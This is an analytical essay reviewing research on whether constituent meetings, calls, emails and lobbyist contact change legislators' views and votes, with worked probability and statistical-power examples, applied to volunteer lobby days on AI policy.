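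The political scientist Jennifer Victor, quoted in The Dish's *Can Money Buy A Congressman's Love?* (2014), objected that Kalla and Broockman's findings contradicted this earlier work. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Kalla and Broockman found no clear effect of money on whether an office agreed to meet, only on whom it sent. The staffers in the 1996 exercise also knew researchers were watching, which gave them a good reason not to favour a PAC. The offices CREDO approached didn't know about the experiment, so their behaviour is better evidence of money's effect.

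The same worry applies to the advantage for constituents, since favouring them is the respectable answer. The advantage does match what schedulers say about their work. One House scheduler, quoted by Roll Call, said that requests from constituents in the district take priority over every other type.

Brodbeck, Harrigan and Smith (2013) report a less encouraging result in *Citizen and lobbyist access to Members of Congress*. In 2010, one of them phoned all 100 Senate offices to ask for a meeting about a health care bill, first as a private citizen and later as a registered lobbyist. The citizen got 7 meetings and the lobbyist got 27. But the caller could be a constituent of only two senators, so the citizen's calls mostly show how offices treat people from other states. The lobbyist also called second, when the offices might have been more receptive for other reasons. Only eight offices asked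 whether the lobbyist had an interest in the senator's state, so a volunteer who lives there should mention it in the first line of the request.

Organised groups can get meetings with congressional offices even when none of their members are constituents. Particle physicists travel to Washington every year to ask Congress for research funding. According to the *Summary Report for Snowmass Community Engagement Frontier Topical Group 06* (2022), they visited about 70% of House and Senate offices in 2017 and all of them in 2019, when nearly 70 people took part. Seventy people can live in at most 70 of the 435 House districts, so most of the House visits that year can't have been constituent meetings. A lobby day on AI could probably reach many offices this way, but those offices would learn little about their own voters' views.

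### What staffers say about visits

Campaign groups often cite the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys as evidence that meetings work. Between 2004 and 2016, the foundation ran nine surveys of congressional staff and four of citizen advocates, with more than 1,200 responses altogether, according to Roll Call's *Report Shows 'Untapped Power' of Constituent Advocacy* (2017). Fitch and colleagues report that 99% of staffers in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015 said a personal visit by constituents would sway an undecided lawmaker "some" or "a lot".

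These percentages combine staffers who answered "a lot of influence" with those who answered "some." RESULTS's *We're Doing It Right!*, a campaign group's page about one of the foundation's polls, reports that of more than 250 staffers, 46% said face-to-face meetings had a lot of influence and 51% said some. "Some influence" is a low standard. In the same poll, 90% of staffers said individually written letters had at least some influence, and 80% said the same of letters to the editor.

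The question was also hypothetical. It asked how much influence each method "might" have if the member had not already reached a firm decision, as reproduced in slides from NADO (2014), an association of regional development organisations. A staffer could truthfully answer "a lot" without ever having seen a visit change a vote. The question did not cover members who had already made up their minds or who would follow their party.

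Staffers also have reasons to give a flattering answer. Their bosses are supposed to represent constituents, and Furnas notes that staffers learn not to reveal that donors have influence. In the chart of the foundation's results, a lobbyist's visit ranks below a constituent's phone call, yet the lobbyist in Brodbeck and colleagues' study got nearly four times as many meetings as the citizen. Access isn't the same as influence, but it would be odd for offices to give so much time to people they find so unpersuasive.

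Fitch and colleagues draw on their own experience as well as the surveys. All three are former congressional staffers, with a combined 70 years of working for Congress or closely with it, and their foundation has dealt with thousands of staffers and members. That experience, and the similar results over eleven years, make it unlikely that the answers are a fluke of one survey. But the experience and the surveys share the weakness of relying on what staffers say. The foundation's findings are therefore more useful for deciding how to request a meeting than for predicting its outcome.

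### From a meeting to a recommendation

In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022) asked 436 congressional staffers what they would do after agreeing to meet. They described a meeting request and randomly varied what the person wanted, what information they offered and whether they were a constituent, a donor to the member's campaign, a lobbyist for a consumer group or a lobbyist for a large business. Donors and lobbyists were no more likely to get a meeting than constituents.

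Because this was a survey, it doesn't overturn Kalla and Broockman's result. Furnas suggests that staffers may favour donors but have convinced themselves that they don't. Only about 5% of the staffers who received the survey responded, and it didn't ask whether the visitor would meet the member or a junior aide. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* (Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez) also found no evidence of an advantage for donors, but it studied requests to US municipalities for public records, which are very different from requests for meetings in Congress.

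Furnas reports that 70% of staffers said they were at least somewhat likely to take the meeting. Of those, 49% were likely to use the visitor's information when preparing recommendations for their boss, and 29% of that group were likely to recommend siding with the visitor. That leaves about one staffer in ten. The exact figure means little because the answers were hypothetical, but even by staffers' own account, most meetings would not lead them to recommend siding with the visitor.

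The visitor's identity had no effect on that last step. Staffers were more willing to recommend stopping a bill than introducing one, which takes an office far more work. Volunteers on AI mostly want new laws, so their requests are usually the harder kind, though cosponsoring an existing bill is easier than writing one.

Staffers in Democratic offices were also more likely to side with a visitor who brought evidence from a centre-left think tank, and those in Republican offices with one who brought it from a centre-right think tank. Compared with bringing a local poll, bringing evidence from the opposing side's think tank lowered the chance that a staffer would side with the visitor about twice as much as evidence from the office's own side raised it. A volunteer can make the same request in every office, but should check who published a handout before leaving it there.

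## What a visit tells a legislator about voters

The argument for constituent meetings assumes that legislators' offices are unsure what their voters think about AI, and that a few visitors can change an office's estimate. How much the estimate should change depends on how much effort the visitors made and how they came to be there.

### Cost and selection

Submitting a campaign's online form takes seconds, so people who barely care about an issue may do it. Meeting a legislator takes preparation and may cost a day's pay and a train fare. Economists call such an action a costly signal. People who care a great deal will go to that trouble and most others won't, so a legislator can learn something about how much a visitor cares.

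In *Outside Lobbying* (1998), the political scientist Ken Kollman applied this idea to interest groups' campaigns to get the public to press policymakers. Kollman argues that legislators can often learn from polls which side of an issue is more popular, but find it harder to learn how much voters care. Groups struggle to mobilise people over something that doesn't matter to them, so a successful mobilisation is evidence that it does. Polls on AI can leave legislators with the same uncertainty. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which about half of Democrats and half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That figure doesn't show whether any of those people would change their vote over AI, but a constituent's willingness to give up a day to talk about it suggests that at least one might.

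Visitors select themselves. Someone terrified of human extinction will take the day off even if none of their neighbours agree. The effort a visit takes is therefore good evidence of how strongly the visitors feel, but much weaker evidence of how many other people agree with them.

Even a few unusual visitors may matter to a legislator who is thinking ahead. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues that legislators try to anticipate opinions that voters don't yet hold. Most voters ignore most bills, but an opponent or a journalist can later draw their attention to how a legislator voted. The legislator is in most danger when voters notice a harm and can connect it to a government action and to their own legislator's part in it.

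On Arnold's account, visitors are useful because they suggest how other people might react, which is another reason for an office to learn more from a nurse's alarm than from an AI researcher's. The account also gives visitors a reason to make specific requests, because a legislator who had refused to cosponsor an evaluation bill would have more to explain after an accident than one who had only heard a general warning.

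### How far five visitors should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. To find how probable a claim is after some evidence, take how probable it was before, multiply by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and divide by how likely the evidence was overall. Let C mean that concern about AI is widespread in a district, and V that five constituents visit the office about it. P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given":

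P(C | V) = P(V | C) × P(C) ÷ P(V)

P(V) = P(V | C) × P(C) + P(V | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose a legislator's staff think either 40% of voters are seriously worried about AI or only 10% are. They initially give the higher figure a 20% chance. Their average estimate of the share of worried voters is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

Five constituents now turn up unprompted. Staff think such a visit has a 30% chance of happening in any one year if concern is widespread and a 5% chance if it is rare. The visit therefore raises the probability that concern is widespread from 20% to (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.10, or 60%. The estimated share of worried voters rises from 16% to 28%.

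If an organisation recruited the five visitors and flew them in, the legislator learns much less from the visit. A determined organisation could find five worried people almost anywhere, so the chance of the visit might be 90% if concern is widespread and 75% if it is rare. The visit then raises the probability of widespread concern only from 20% to 23%, and the estimated share of worried voters from 16% to 17%.

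| How the five visitors came | Chance of the visit if concern is widespread | Chance if concern is rare | Probability afterwards that concern is widespread | Estimated share of worried voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 30% | 5% | 60% | 28% |
| Invited by an organisation, but paid their own way | 60% | 30% | 33% | 20% |
| Recruited and flown in | 90% | 75% | 23% | 17% |

The visitors could be equally sincere and use the same words in all three cases. The cases differ in how surprising the visit would be in a district where hardly anyone was worried. Most lobby days probably belong near the middle row, since an organisation invites the volunteers but they still give up their time.

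Offices don't do this arithmetic, but the example suggests that volunteers should tell the office if they paid their own fares, or if their church group was discussing AI before any campaign contacted it. Staff could also ask the organiser how many people in the district received an invitation, because five visitors out of ten people invited are much better evidence of local concern than five out of 5,000. Staff shouldn't count the five visitors as five independent pieces of evidence, since one organiser's work can explain them all.

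### How badly offices estimate opinion

Legislators who misjudge their voters' views have more to learn from a visit, and many do misjudge them. For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2017), Broockman and Skovron asked about 1,800 state legislators and candidates in 2014 what percentage of people in their district agreed with various policies. They compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 members of the public. On average, 84% of people in these districts supported background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians guessed 48%. For a ban on assault rifles, average support was 57% and the average guess was 39%. Some errors were smaller. Support for same-sex marriage was 57%, and the politicians guessed 50%.

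Politicians overestimated how conservative their voters were on all seven issues. Republicans accounted for much of this error, though Democrats made it too. The politicians had a sense of how their district compared with others, since their guesses were higher where actual support was higher. But they misjudged the level of support, so they were often wrong about which side had a majority.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that part of the cause is who contacts politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, but the possibility should worry anyone who organises visits, because contact from constituents could make a politician's picture of the district less accurate.

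Congressional staff are no better at judging what constituents think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) used the same survey of 101 senior staffers as *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*. More than 80% said constituents' opinions or communications were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. Yet 91% underestimated local support for gun background checks, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Staffers with longer service were no more accurate, and generally neither were those whose boss faced a close election.

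On each of the five issues, staffers who favoured a policy gave higher estimates of constituent support than staffers who opposed it, by between 17 and 36 percentage points. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Furnas discusses later research on unelected elites, who also tended to think the public agreed with them but showed less sign of an overall conservative bias. A staffer who thinks AI risk is science fiction may therefore assume that the district agrees, and a visit from worried residents would at least give the staffer a reason to check.

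Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups, relative to unions, environmental groups and gun-control groups, made larger errors in estimating voters' opinions. This correlation can't show whether contact with business caused the errors, partly because the business groups in the survey were also mostly conservative.

The survey's experiment with imagined letters comes closer to a test because Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staffers judged the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for people described simply as constituents and 29% for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. More than a third of staffers who read about the nonprofit's members said the letters weren't representative at all, compared with about 10% of those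 who read about ordinary constituents.

Each version of the letter went to only 17 to 36 staffers, and staffers may respond differently in a meeting. Still, volunteers seem likely to put themselves at some disadvantage by introducing themselves as members of a campaign group. The nurse in the earlier example was probably right to begin with her nineteen years at the hospital. If a group helped her prepare, she should still name it, but she needn't do so in her first sentence.

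### Whether better information changes what legislators do

Legislators' ignorance of public opinion matters for lobbying only if they would act differently once they knew more. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. The experiment was small, since New Mexico has only 112 legislators, but it measured real votes. Broockman and Skovron cite it alongside other experiments in which constituents' phone calls changed votes.

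Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, had far less success. In two field experiments, they invited a total of 2,346 sitting US legislators to consult an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large 2016 survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

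The difference could come from how the information reached the legislators. In New Mexico, they received results about a decision they were about to make. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look up the information on a dashboard that wasn't tied to an imminent vote. Many may have ignored the invitation because they were busy, but that wouldn't explain why looking at the dashboard helped so little. Legislators may also find it easier to accept a new poll about a spending plan than one that contradicts a long-held belief about a familiar issue.

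The experiments also measured different outcomes: Butler and Nickerson looked at votes, and Kalla and Porter at whether legislators' estimates improved. Nobody has run the two designs side by side, so these explanations remain guesses, and chance may account for some of the difference in results.

A constituent meeting resembles the New Mexico experiment in that someone brings the information to the office and can time the visit for a decision on a particular bill. But the New Mexico legislators received a proper survey of their district, and five self-selected visitors are a poor substitute for one. If a trustworthy local poll exists, volunteers could bring it to show how many people are worried about AI risk, and use the meeting to show how much the issue matters to some of them.

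### Numbers, unity and commitment

Politicians may also respond to what a group looks like. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters impress those in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested this on 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers. Each watched two invented television reports about a demonstration for a clearer and more humane asylum system. The demonstrators' demand stayed the same, but the researchers varied how they behaved:

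- Worthy demonstrators were calm, while unworthy ones broke shop windows.
- United demonstrators had a single message, while divided ones had various reasons for coming.
- A large crowd had more than 5,000 people, which was more than expected. A small one had about 500, which was fewer than expected.
- Committed demonstrators had marched ten days earlier and planned to return the next week, while the others had no further plans.

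Afterwards the politicians rated how much the issue interested them, how far they agreed with the demonstrators, and whether they would consider acting, for example by asking a question in parliament. Numbers and unity were the most persuasive features and affected all three ratings. Worthiness affected agreement, and commitment affected only the importance politicians gave the issue. The result for commitment fits Kollman's idea that action that takes effort mainly shows how much people care. The politicians' existing views on asylum also strongly affected their ratings, but those who disagreed with the demonstrators responded to these features about as much as those who agreed.

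The politicians watched television and reported intentions that they may never have acted on. A meeting of five people can't display numbers in the same way, but displaying unity is easier. Volunteers who disagree about whether to ask for a treaty or an evaluation bill would do better to agree beforehand on which to raise first than to argue about it in front of a staffer.

### Suspicion of manufactured support

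The larger and more united organisers make a group, the more reason an office has to wonder who is behind it. "Astroturf" is the usual insult for support that a sponsor has manufactured to look spontaneous. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studies consulting firms that companies and other clients pay to get citizens to contact officials. These firms mostly look for real people who already lean towards the client's view. So a visitor can be sincere even when somebody paid to find them, but a sponsor that hid its part may still have misled the office.

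Humans First, a US group that wants stricter rules for AI, faced the accusation in 2026. Two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, incorporated it in January, and the Center lent it start-up money. It launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it rebranded a month later as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, now leads it.

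Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement, built by effective altruists to get their ideas about regulation past conservatives. Critics of Humans First point to Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy had given the Center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Transformer also discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder.

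Kremer rejects the charge. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that her group had taken no money from him. But she later told Transformer that Humans First hadn't yet repaid the Center's loan, and declined to say how large it was. The critics are right that an AI-safety organisation created the group, but that doesn't make its supporters fake.

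More than 30 people clearly cared enough to demonstrate against a data centre in New Jersey in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, as part of a national day of protest called by Humans First. But most of those Transformer spoke to knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and their politics ranged from left to right. In October the group published an "America First" platform that went well beyond data centres (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). A legislator who counted the protesters as 30 supporters of that platform would have been badly mistaken.

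Opponents of regulation invite the same suspicion. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes how Build American AI, which has industry funding, built a mailing list mostly through paid advertisements and presented it as evidence of grassroots activism.

Visitors who come on their own provide weaker evidence of voters' concern if the office suspects that an organisation sent them. In the invented example, five unprompted visitors raised the probability of widespread concern from 20% to 60%. Suppose the office can't tell whether they came unprompted or an organisation flew them in, and before the visit it thought the two equally likely. The probability then rises only to 27%, because flown-in groups turn up so much more often that the office should suspect it is looking at one. Visitors who came on their own can avoid most of this loss by explaining at the start who arranged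 the meeting and who paid for the journey. Volunteers recruited by an organisation should say so too. The office will learn less about the district from their visit, but it will have no reason to feel deceived if it later finds out who sent them.

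## What field experiments show about contact and votes

Volunteers mostly bring legislators emails, calls and visits, not district surveys like the one that changed votes in New Mexico. Comparing the legislators a campaign contacted with the ones it didn't usually gives a misleading picture of whether this contact changes votes.

### Why visited legislators differ from the rest

Campaigns choose whom to visit. Lobbyists mostly go to allies, who can help advance a bill, and to undecided legislators whose votes could determine whether it passes. They tend not to visit firm opponents. Offices also choose whom to meet, and one that already likes a cause is more likely to agree to a meeting.

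Suppose a chamber has 100 members. Forty are friendly to a bill, and 80% of them will vote for it, as will 20% of the other 60. A campaign visits 30 of the friendly members and 10 of the others, and changes nobody's mind. The bill gets votes from 26 of the 40 members the campaign visited (65%) and 18 of the 60 it didn't (30%). The campaign could truthfully report a gap of 35 percentage points, even though its visits didn't change any votes.

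The error can also make visits look less effective than they are. If a campaign skips its safest supporters and concentrates on undecided members, the members it visited may vote for the bill less often than the ones it skipped, even if it won several of them over. Researchers can adjust for party and past votes, but campaigns also act on information that no dataset records, such as an encouraging remark from a staffer.

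A field experiment removes the problem by choosing at random which legislators the campaign contacts. Friendly members are then as likely to be contacted as hostile ones, so apart from the contact itself, the contacted and uncontacted groups differ only by luck. The standard error measures how far luck typically throws off an estimate. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, which is called the 95% range.

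Some legislators randomly assigned to a meeting will refuse it. Dropping them from the analysis would bring back the original problem, since those who refuse are probably less friendly. Researchers therefore compare all the legislators they assigned to contact, whether or not it took place, against all those they didn't. This understates the effect of a completed meeting, but it estimates the effect a campaign can expect from seeking meetings.

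### Emails and phone calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University has run two experiments on messages to legislators. The earlier one, published in 2009, was with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) reports that Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition used email software to send its supporters' messages to only one group. Legislators in that group gave the policy more support in two pivotal votes. The difference was 20 percentage points, from an average of about three emails per legislator, according to *Writing your representatives*, a post on the effective altruism forum. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, which makes an effect from so few emails more plausible.

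*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes the second experiment, which took place in Michigan in 2011 during a campaign for a law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Rick Cole randomly assigned each of the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A political consulting firm then phoned constituents of the legislators due to receive calls, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm connected them immediately.

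Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote. Increasing the number of calls didn't produce more votes. Bergan suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators hear from so few people on most issues. Bergan also found no sign that the effect depended on the legislator's party, gender, or how competitive the district was. With 148 legislators in four groups, though, the experiment could have detected only very large differences between groups of callers or types of legislator.

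*Writing your representatives* reports that both main results were statistically significant. By the usual standard, this means that luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty, and that the 95% range excludes zero. Since the range extends about equally far above and below the estimate, its upper end is at most about twice the estimate, or 40 points in New Hampshire and 24 in Michigan. The true effects could therefore be very small or very large.

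*Writing your representatives* uses these two experiments to estimate what it would take to pass AI safety laws. Its model starts with the change in votes per message, scales the cost up to Congress by population, then doubles it because members of Congress hear more from everyone. It concludes that 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. Including the value of volunteers' time, it estimates that passing a federal bill would cost around $58 million and a California bill $3.1 million.

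The weak point is the idea of an effect per message. If 22 calls do as much as 65, most of the effect may come from the first few, so dividing it by the number of calls gives a figure with no clear meaning. Scaling the result from Michigan to Congress is also a guess. Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, according to the post, so an extra 22 would be much harder to notice there than in Michigan. The data are, as the post says, "not much to go on", and the same caution applies to the dollar figures.

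### A lobbyist in the office and at a restaurant

A legislator's office can count emails and calls and then forget them, but it has to give a meeting some attention. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of meeting in California. The researchers describe the design in a Good Authority article, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. They randomly divided all of the state's legislators into thirds. A professional lobbyist asked to meet one third in their Capitol offices and another third at a local restaurant, and did not contact the rest. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staffer to support a state policy and say so on social media.

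Legislators in the restaurant group were over 25 percentage points more likely to publicly support the policy than those in either other group. The office meetings had no detectable effect. Restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's, which suggests that they mostly got sympathetic legislators to speak up.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer put it at 12 points. Offices that declined would lower an average taken over everyone invited, but Grose and colleagues say most accepted, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40. With groups that small, chance could move the estimate by up to 22 points in either direction.

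The finding about offices is just as imprecise, and it matters more to volunteers because they usually meet people in offices. Even if only one legislator in twenty would have posted without any contact, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points each way. If office visits persuaded one legislator in fifteen, the effect could easily have gone undetected.

### Four experiments without an effect

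*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two unnamed state legislatures. The first, in March 2016, is the closest of all these studies to a volunteer's visit. It covered 81 of the 99 members of the lower house in a Republican-controlled Southern legislature. The visitor was a disabled veteran and former intern there who raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on a public access television show. He wasn't a highly paid professional, but he had far better connections than most citizens.

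The researchers assigned him 24 legislators and, for each one, picked four of sixteen pending bills on veterans' affairs. He arranged the meetings himself and briefed 22 of the 24 in their offices. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to a different set of legislators. The researchers then checked which legislators cosponsored which bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the veteran briefed them on, compared with 16.3% of bills without a briefing. After adjustment for differences between the bills, the estimated effect of his briefings was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The briefings may have slightly raised or lowered support, but they are unlikely to have raised it by more than about three points.

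Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan employee more than an outside advocate, which is plausible but not established. The staffer seems to have done better, with legislators cosponsoring 26.7% of the bills the staffer covered, but chance had given the staffer some of the more popular bills. Adjusting for that reduces the effect to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be due to chance. The gap between the staffer and the veteran isn't clearly distinguishable from zero either.

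The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. In 2016, a private college's lobbyist emailed 210 legislators asking them to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, student aid and grants for college buildings. Each legislator also got a one-page research summary about one of these items. In 2017, the lobbyist repeated this with 206 legislators and sent the summary by post as well. The summary did not make legislators more likely to tweet in either year.

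In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed roughly half of 196 legislators about student aid and asked them to tweet with a particular hashtag. None of the 196 did, whether emailed or not. The association had also organised an "Advocacy Day", similar to a lobby day, when people from dozens of colleges met legislators on the same subject. The researchers didn't randomise those meetings, so their experiment can't show what the day achieved.

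All effects in the table are in percentage points. The ranges for New Hampshire, Michigan and California are the widest consistent with the reported significance or the group sizes. The other ranges follow from Camp and colleagues' figures.

| Legislature and issue | Legislators | Contact | Outcome | Effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, smoke-free workplaces | 120 | About 3 emails each from supporters | Two votes | +20 | At most 0 to 40 |
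| Michigan, anti-bullying bill | 148 | Constituents' phone calls | Final vote | +11 to 12 | At most 0 to 24 |
| California, a state policy | 120 in three groups | Professional lobbyist at a restaurant | Social media post | Over +25, or +12 according to Camp and colleagues | Up to 22 either way |
| California, same policy | Same | Professional lobbyist in the office | Social media post | None detected | Up to 22 either way |
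| Southern state, 16 veterans' bills | 81 | Citizen advocate in the office | Cosponsorship | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Northern state, 2016, two budget items | 210 | College lobbyist's emailed research | Tweet | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| Northern state, 2017, same items | 206 | Same research, emailed and posted | Tweet | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| Northern state, 2018, student aid | 196 | Trade association president's email | Tweet | 0.0 | At most about 3 |

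### How little a single chamber can show

A legislature has a fixed number of members, and that limits what any experiment in it can detect. Take a chamber of 150 where half the members would vote for a bill without any contact. A campaign contacts 75 of them at random, and this raises their support by 5 points, to 55%. That would be a valuable result for a campaign, since it amounts to nearly four votes. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

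√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 75 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 75) = √0.00663 = 0.081, or about 8 points

To be statistically significant, the observed difference has to be about twice that, or 16 points. The true effect is 5 points, so the result is significant only if chance adds at least 11 more. The probability of a significant result, called the experiment's power, is about 9%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which in this chamber would require a true effect of about 23 points.

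To detect a 5-point effect with 80% power, each group would need this many legislators:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Two such groups total about 3,120 legislators, or about 21 chambers of 150 members each.

Researchers can reduce the number of legislators they need by adjusting for party and past votes. If these account for three-quarters of the variation in how members vote, the adjustment cuts the requirement to about 780 legislators, or a little over five chambers. Researchers can also follow many bills at once. The experiment on veterans' affairs followed sixteen bills in a single chamber and had a standard error of 2.1 points, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6 points.

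Low power also distorts significant results. In the chamber of 150, any significant estimate must be at least 16 points, more than three times the true effect, and about one in twenty significant estimates would point in the wrong direction. If Bergan split the 120 legislators in New Hampshire evenly and the votes were close, a simple comparison there needed a gap of about 18 points to reach significance. The estimate of 20 is just above that, so it could easily be a modest effect enlarged by chance.

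### Why the results conflict

Small samples could explain much of the disagreement. An effect of two or three points would fit within the ranges for New Hampshire, Michigan and the veteran's briefings, though at the edge of each. The Michigan result alone would suggest an effect four or five times as large.

Publication bias would make this worse. If journals prefer striking results, they publish the small experiments that happened to produce large effects and leave out the rest. There are too few experiments to measure the bias, but there are hints of it. Camp and colleagues finished their last experiment in March 2018, and their paper came out in 2023. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan, with mostly negative results, and list no journal for it.

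Bergan thinks calls had a large effect in Michigan because the bill was obscure. Newspapers wrote little about bullying policy and the parties hadn't taken clear sides, so Bergan expects calls to matter less on well-publicised, divisive issues. That seems sensible, but obscurity isn't enough to make contact work. Nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the veterans' bills, and the veteran still had no detectable effect. A state bill on AI that few people have noticed is probably more like the Michigan case than a proposal in Congress that technology companies are fighting, but even there the effect could be small.

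Sending more messages doesn't seem to help, either. National Affairs summarises a survey of state legislators in which the number of messages made no difference to how they responded on prominent issues, and more messages produced a worse response on less prominent ones. The researcher's explanation is that email is now so easy to send that legislators learn little from the volume and instead ask whether they trust the source. This evidence comes from survey answers, and the Michigan calls didn't show the same harm.

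Who delivered the message is a better explanation. In New Hampshire and Michigan, legislators heard from ordinary supporters of a bill, many or all of them their own voters. In the experiments that found no effect, they heard from advocates who brought facts about a policy. Yan tested both kinds of messenger, which avoids comparing different states and years. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. We would expect this if legislators learn mainly about their voters from such contact.

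But Camp and colleagues' experiments also tested a narrower question than the others. In 2016 and 2017, every legislator in the Northern state was asked to tweet, so the experiments tested only the effect of adding a research summary to the request. The experiment on veterans' bills partly compared the four bills a legislator had heard about with the other twelve bills before the same legislator. If meeting a disabled veteran made a legislator warmer towards all sixteen, the comparison would miss much of that effect. Only the 2018 experiment compared contact with no contact. It measured whether legislators used a hashtag, and none did.

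The effect of timing is harder to assess. Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists arrived late, when the text of the bills was mostly settled, and that lobbying may do more while legislators are still deciding what to put in a bill. But late contact can work. Bergan and Cole found an effect on the final vote on a bill the coalition was already campaigning for. The stage a bill has reached may matter less than whether the legislator has taken a position on it, and many of the Michigan legislators in Bergan and Cole's study might not have.

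The two budget experiments allow a limited test of repetition and timing, because most legislators took part in both. Camp and colleagues compared legislators who got the research on a budget item in the first year, the second year, both years or neither. Support in the second year was between 1.2% and 3.2% in all four groups, a total of nine endorsements. That is far too few to show whether building a relationship over several visits would work.

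Legislators also influence each other. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, argues that changing one legislator's mind can change others', because they work closely together and take cues from colleagues. If so, contacting one member also affects members in the comparison group, and the measured difference is smaller than the real effect. For example, if contact raises support by 10 points among the members contacted and by 4 among their colleagues in the comparison group, the measured difference will be only 6 points.

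Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, reports results from a study that used both a staffer and an advocate, apparently the one on veterans' bills. When the staffer briefed a legislator's colleagues, the legislator's own support rose by 6.4 points, with a standard error of 3.0, after adjustment for differences between bills and legislators. When the advocate briefed them, it rose by 4.4 points, with the same standard error. The second result could be due to chance, but the veteran may have had an indirect effect, through colleagues, that didn't show up among the legislators he met.

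Legislators' influence on one another can't explain why Bergan found effects and Camp and colleagues didn't, since it would have shrunk the estimates in New Hampshire and Michigan too. But it matters for a lobby day, which reaches many offices in the same building at once. It would also fit ControlAI's experience at Westminster, where backers became easier to recruit as their number grew.

### From these experiments to a lobby day

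None of these experiments tested in-person meetings between legislators and unpaid constituents. The New Hampshire experiment tested emails, the Michigan one tested phone calls, and the California one tested meetings with a professional lobbyist. The veteran did meet legislators in person, but he can't have been a constituent of all 22. The three experiments in the Northern state tested written material from professional advocates. Kalla and Broockman did arrange meetings for constituents, but they sent every office a meeting request and randomised only how it described the visitors.

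A visit could have a larger effect than the Michigan calls because it takes more effort. It could also have a smaller effect, because a lobby day may bring an office only two or three people, all members of a campaign. In Michigan, at least 20 or so people called each legislator, and they were people who happened to agree when a stranger phoned them. The requests also differ, since most politicians would find it easier to support an anti-bullying policy than to call for an international halt to superintelligence.

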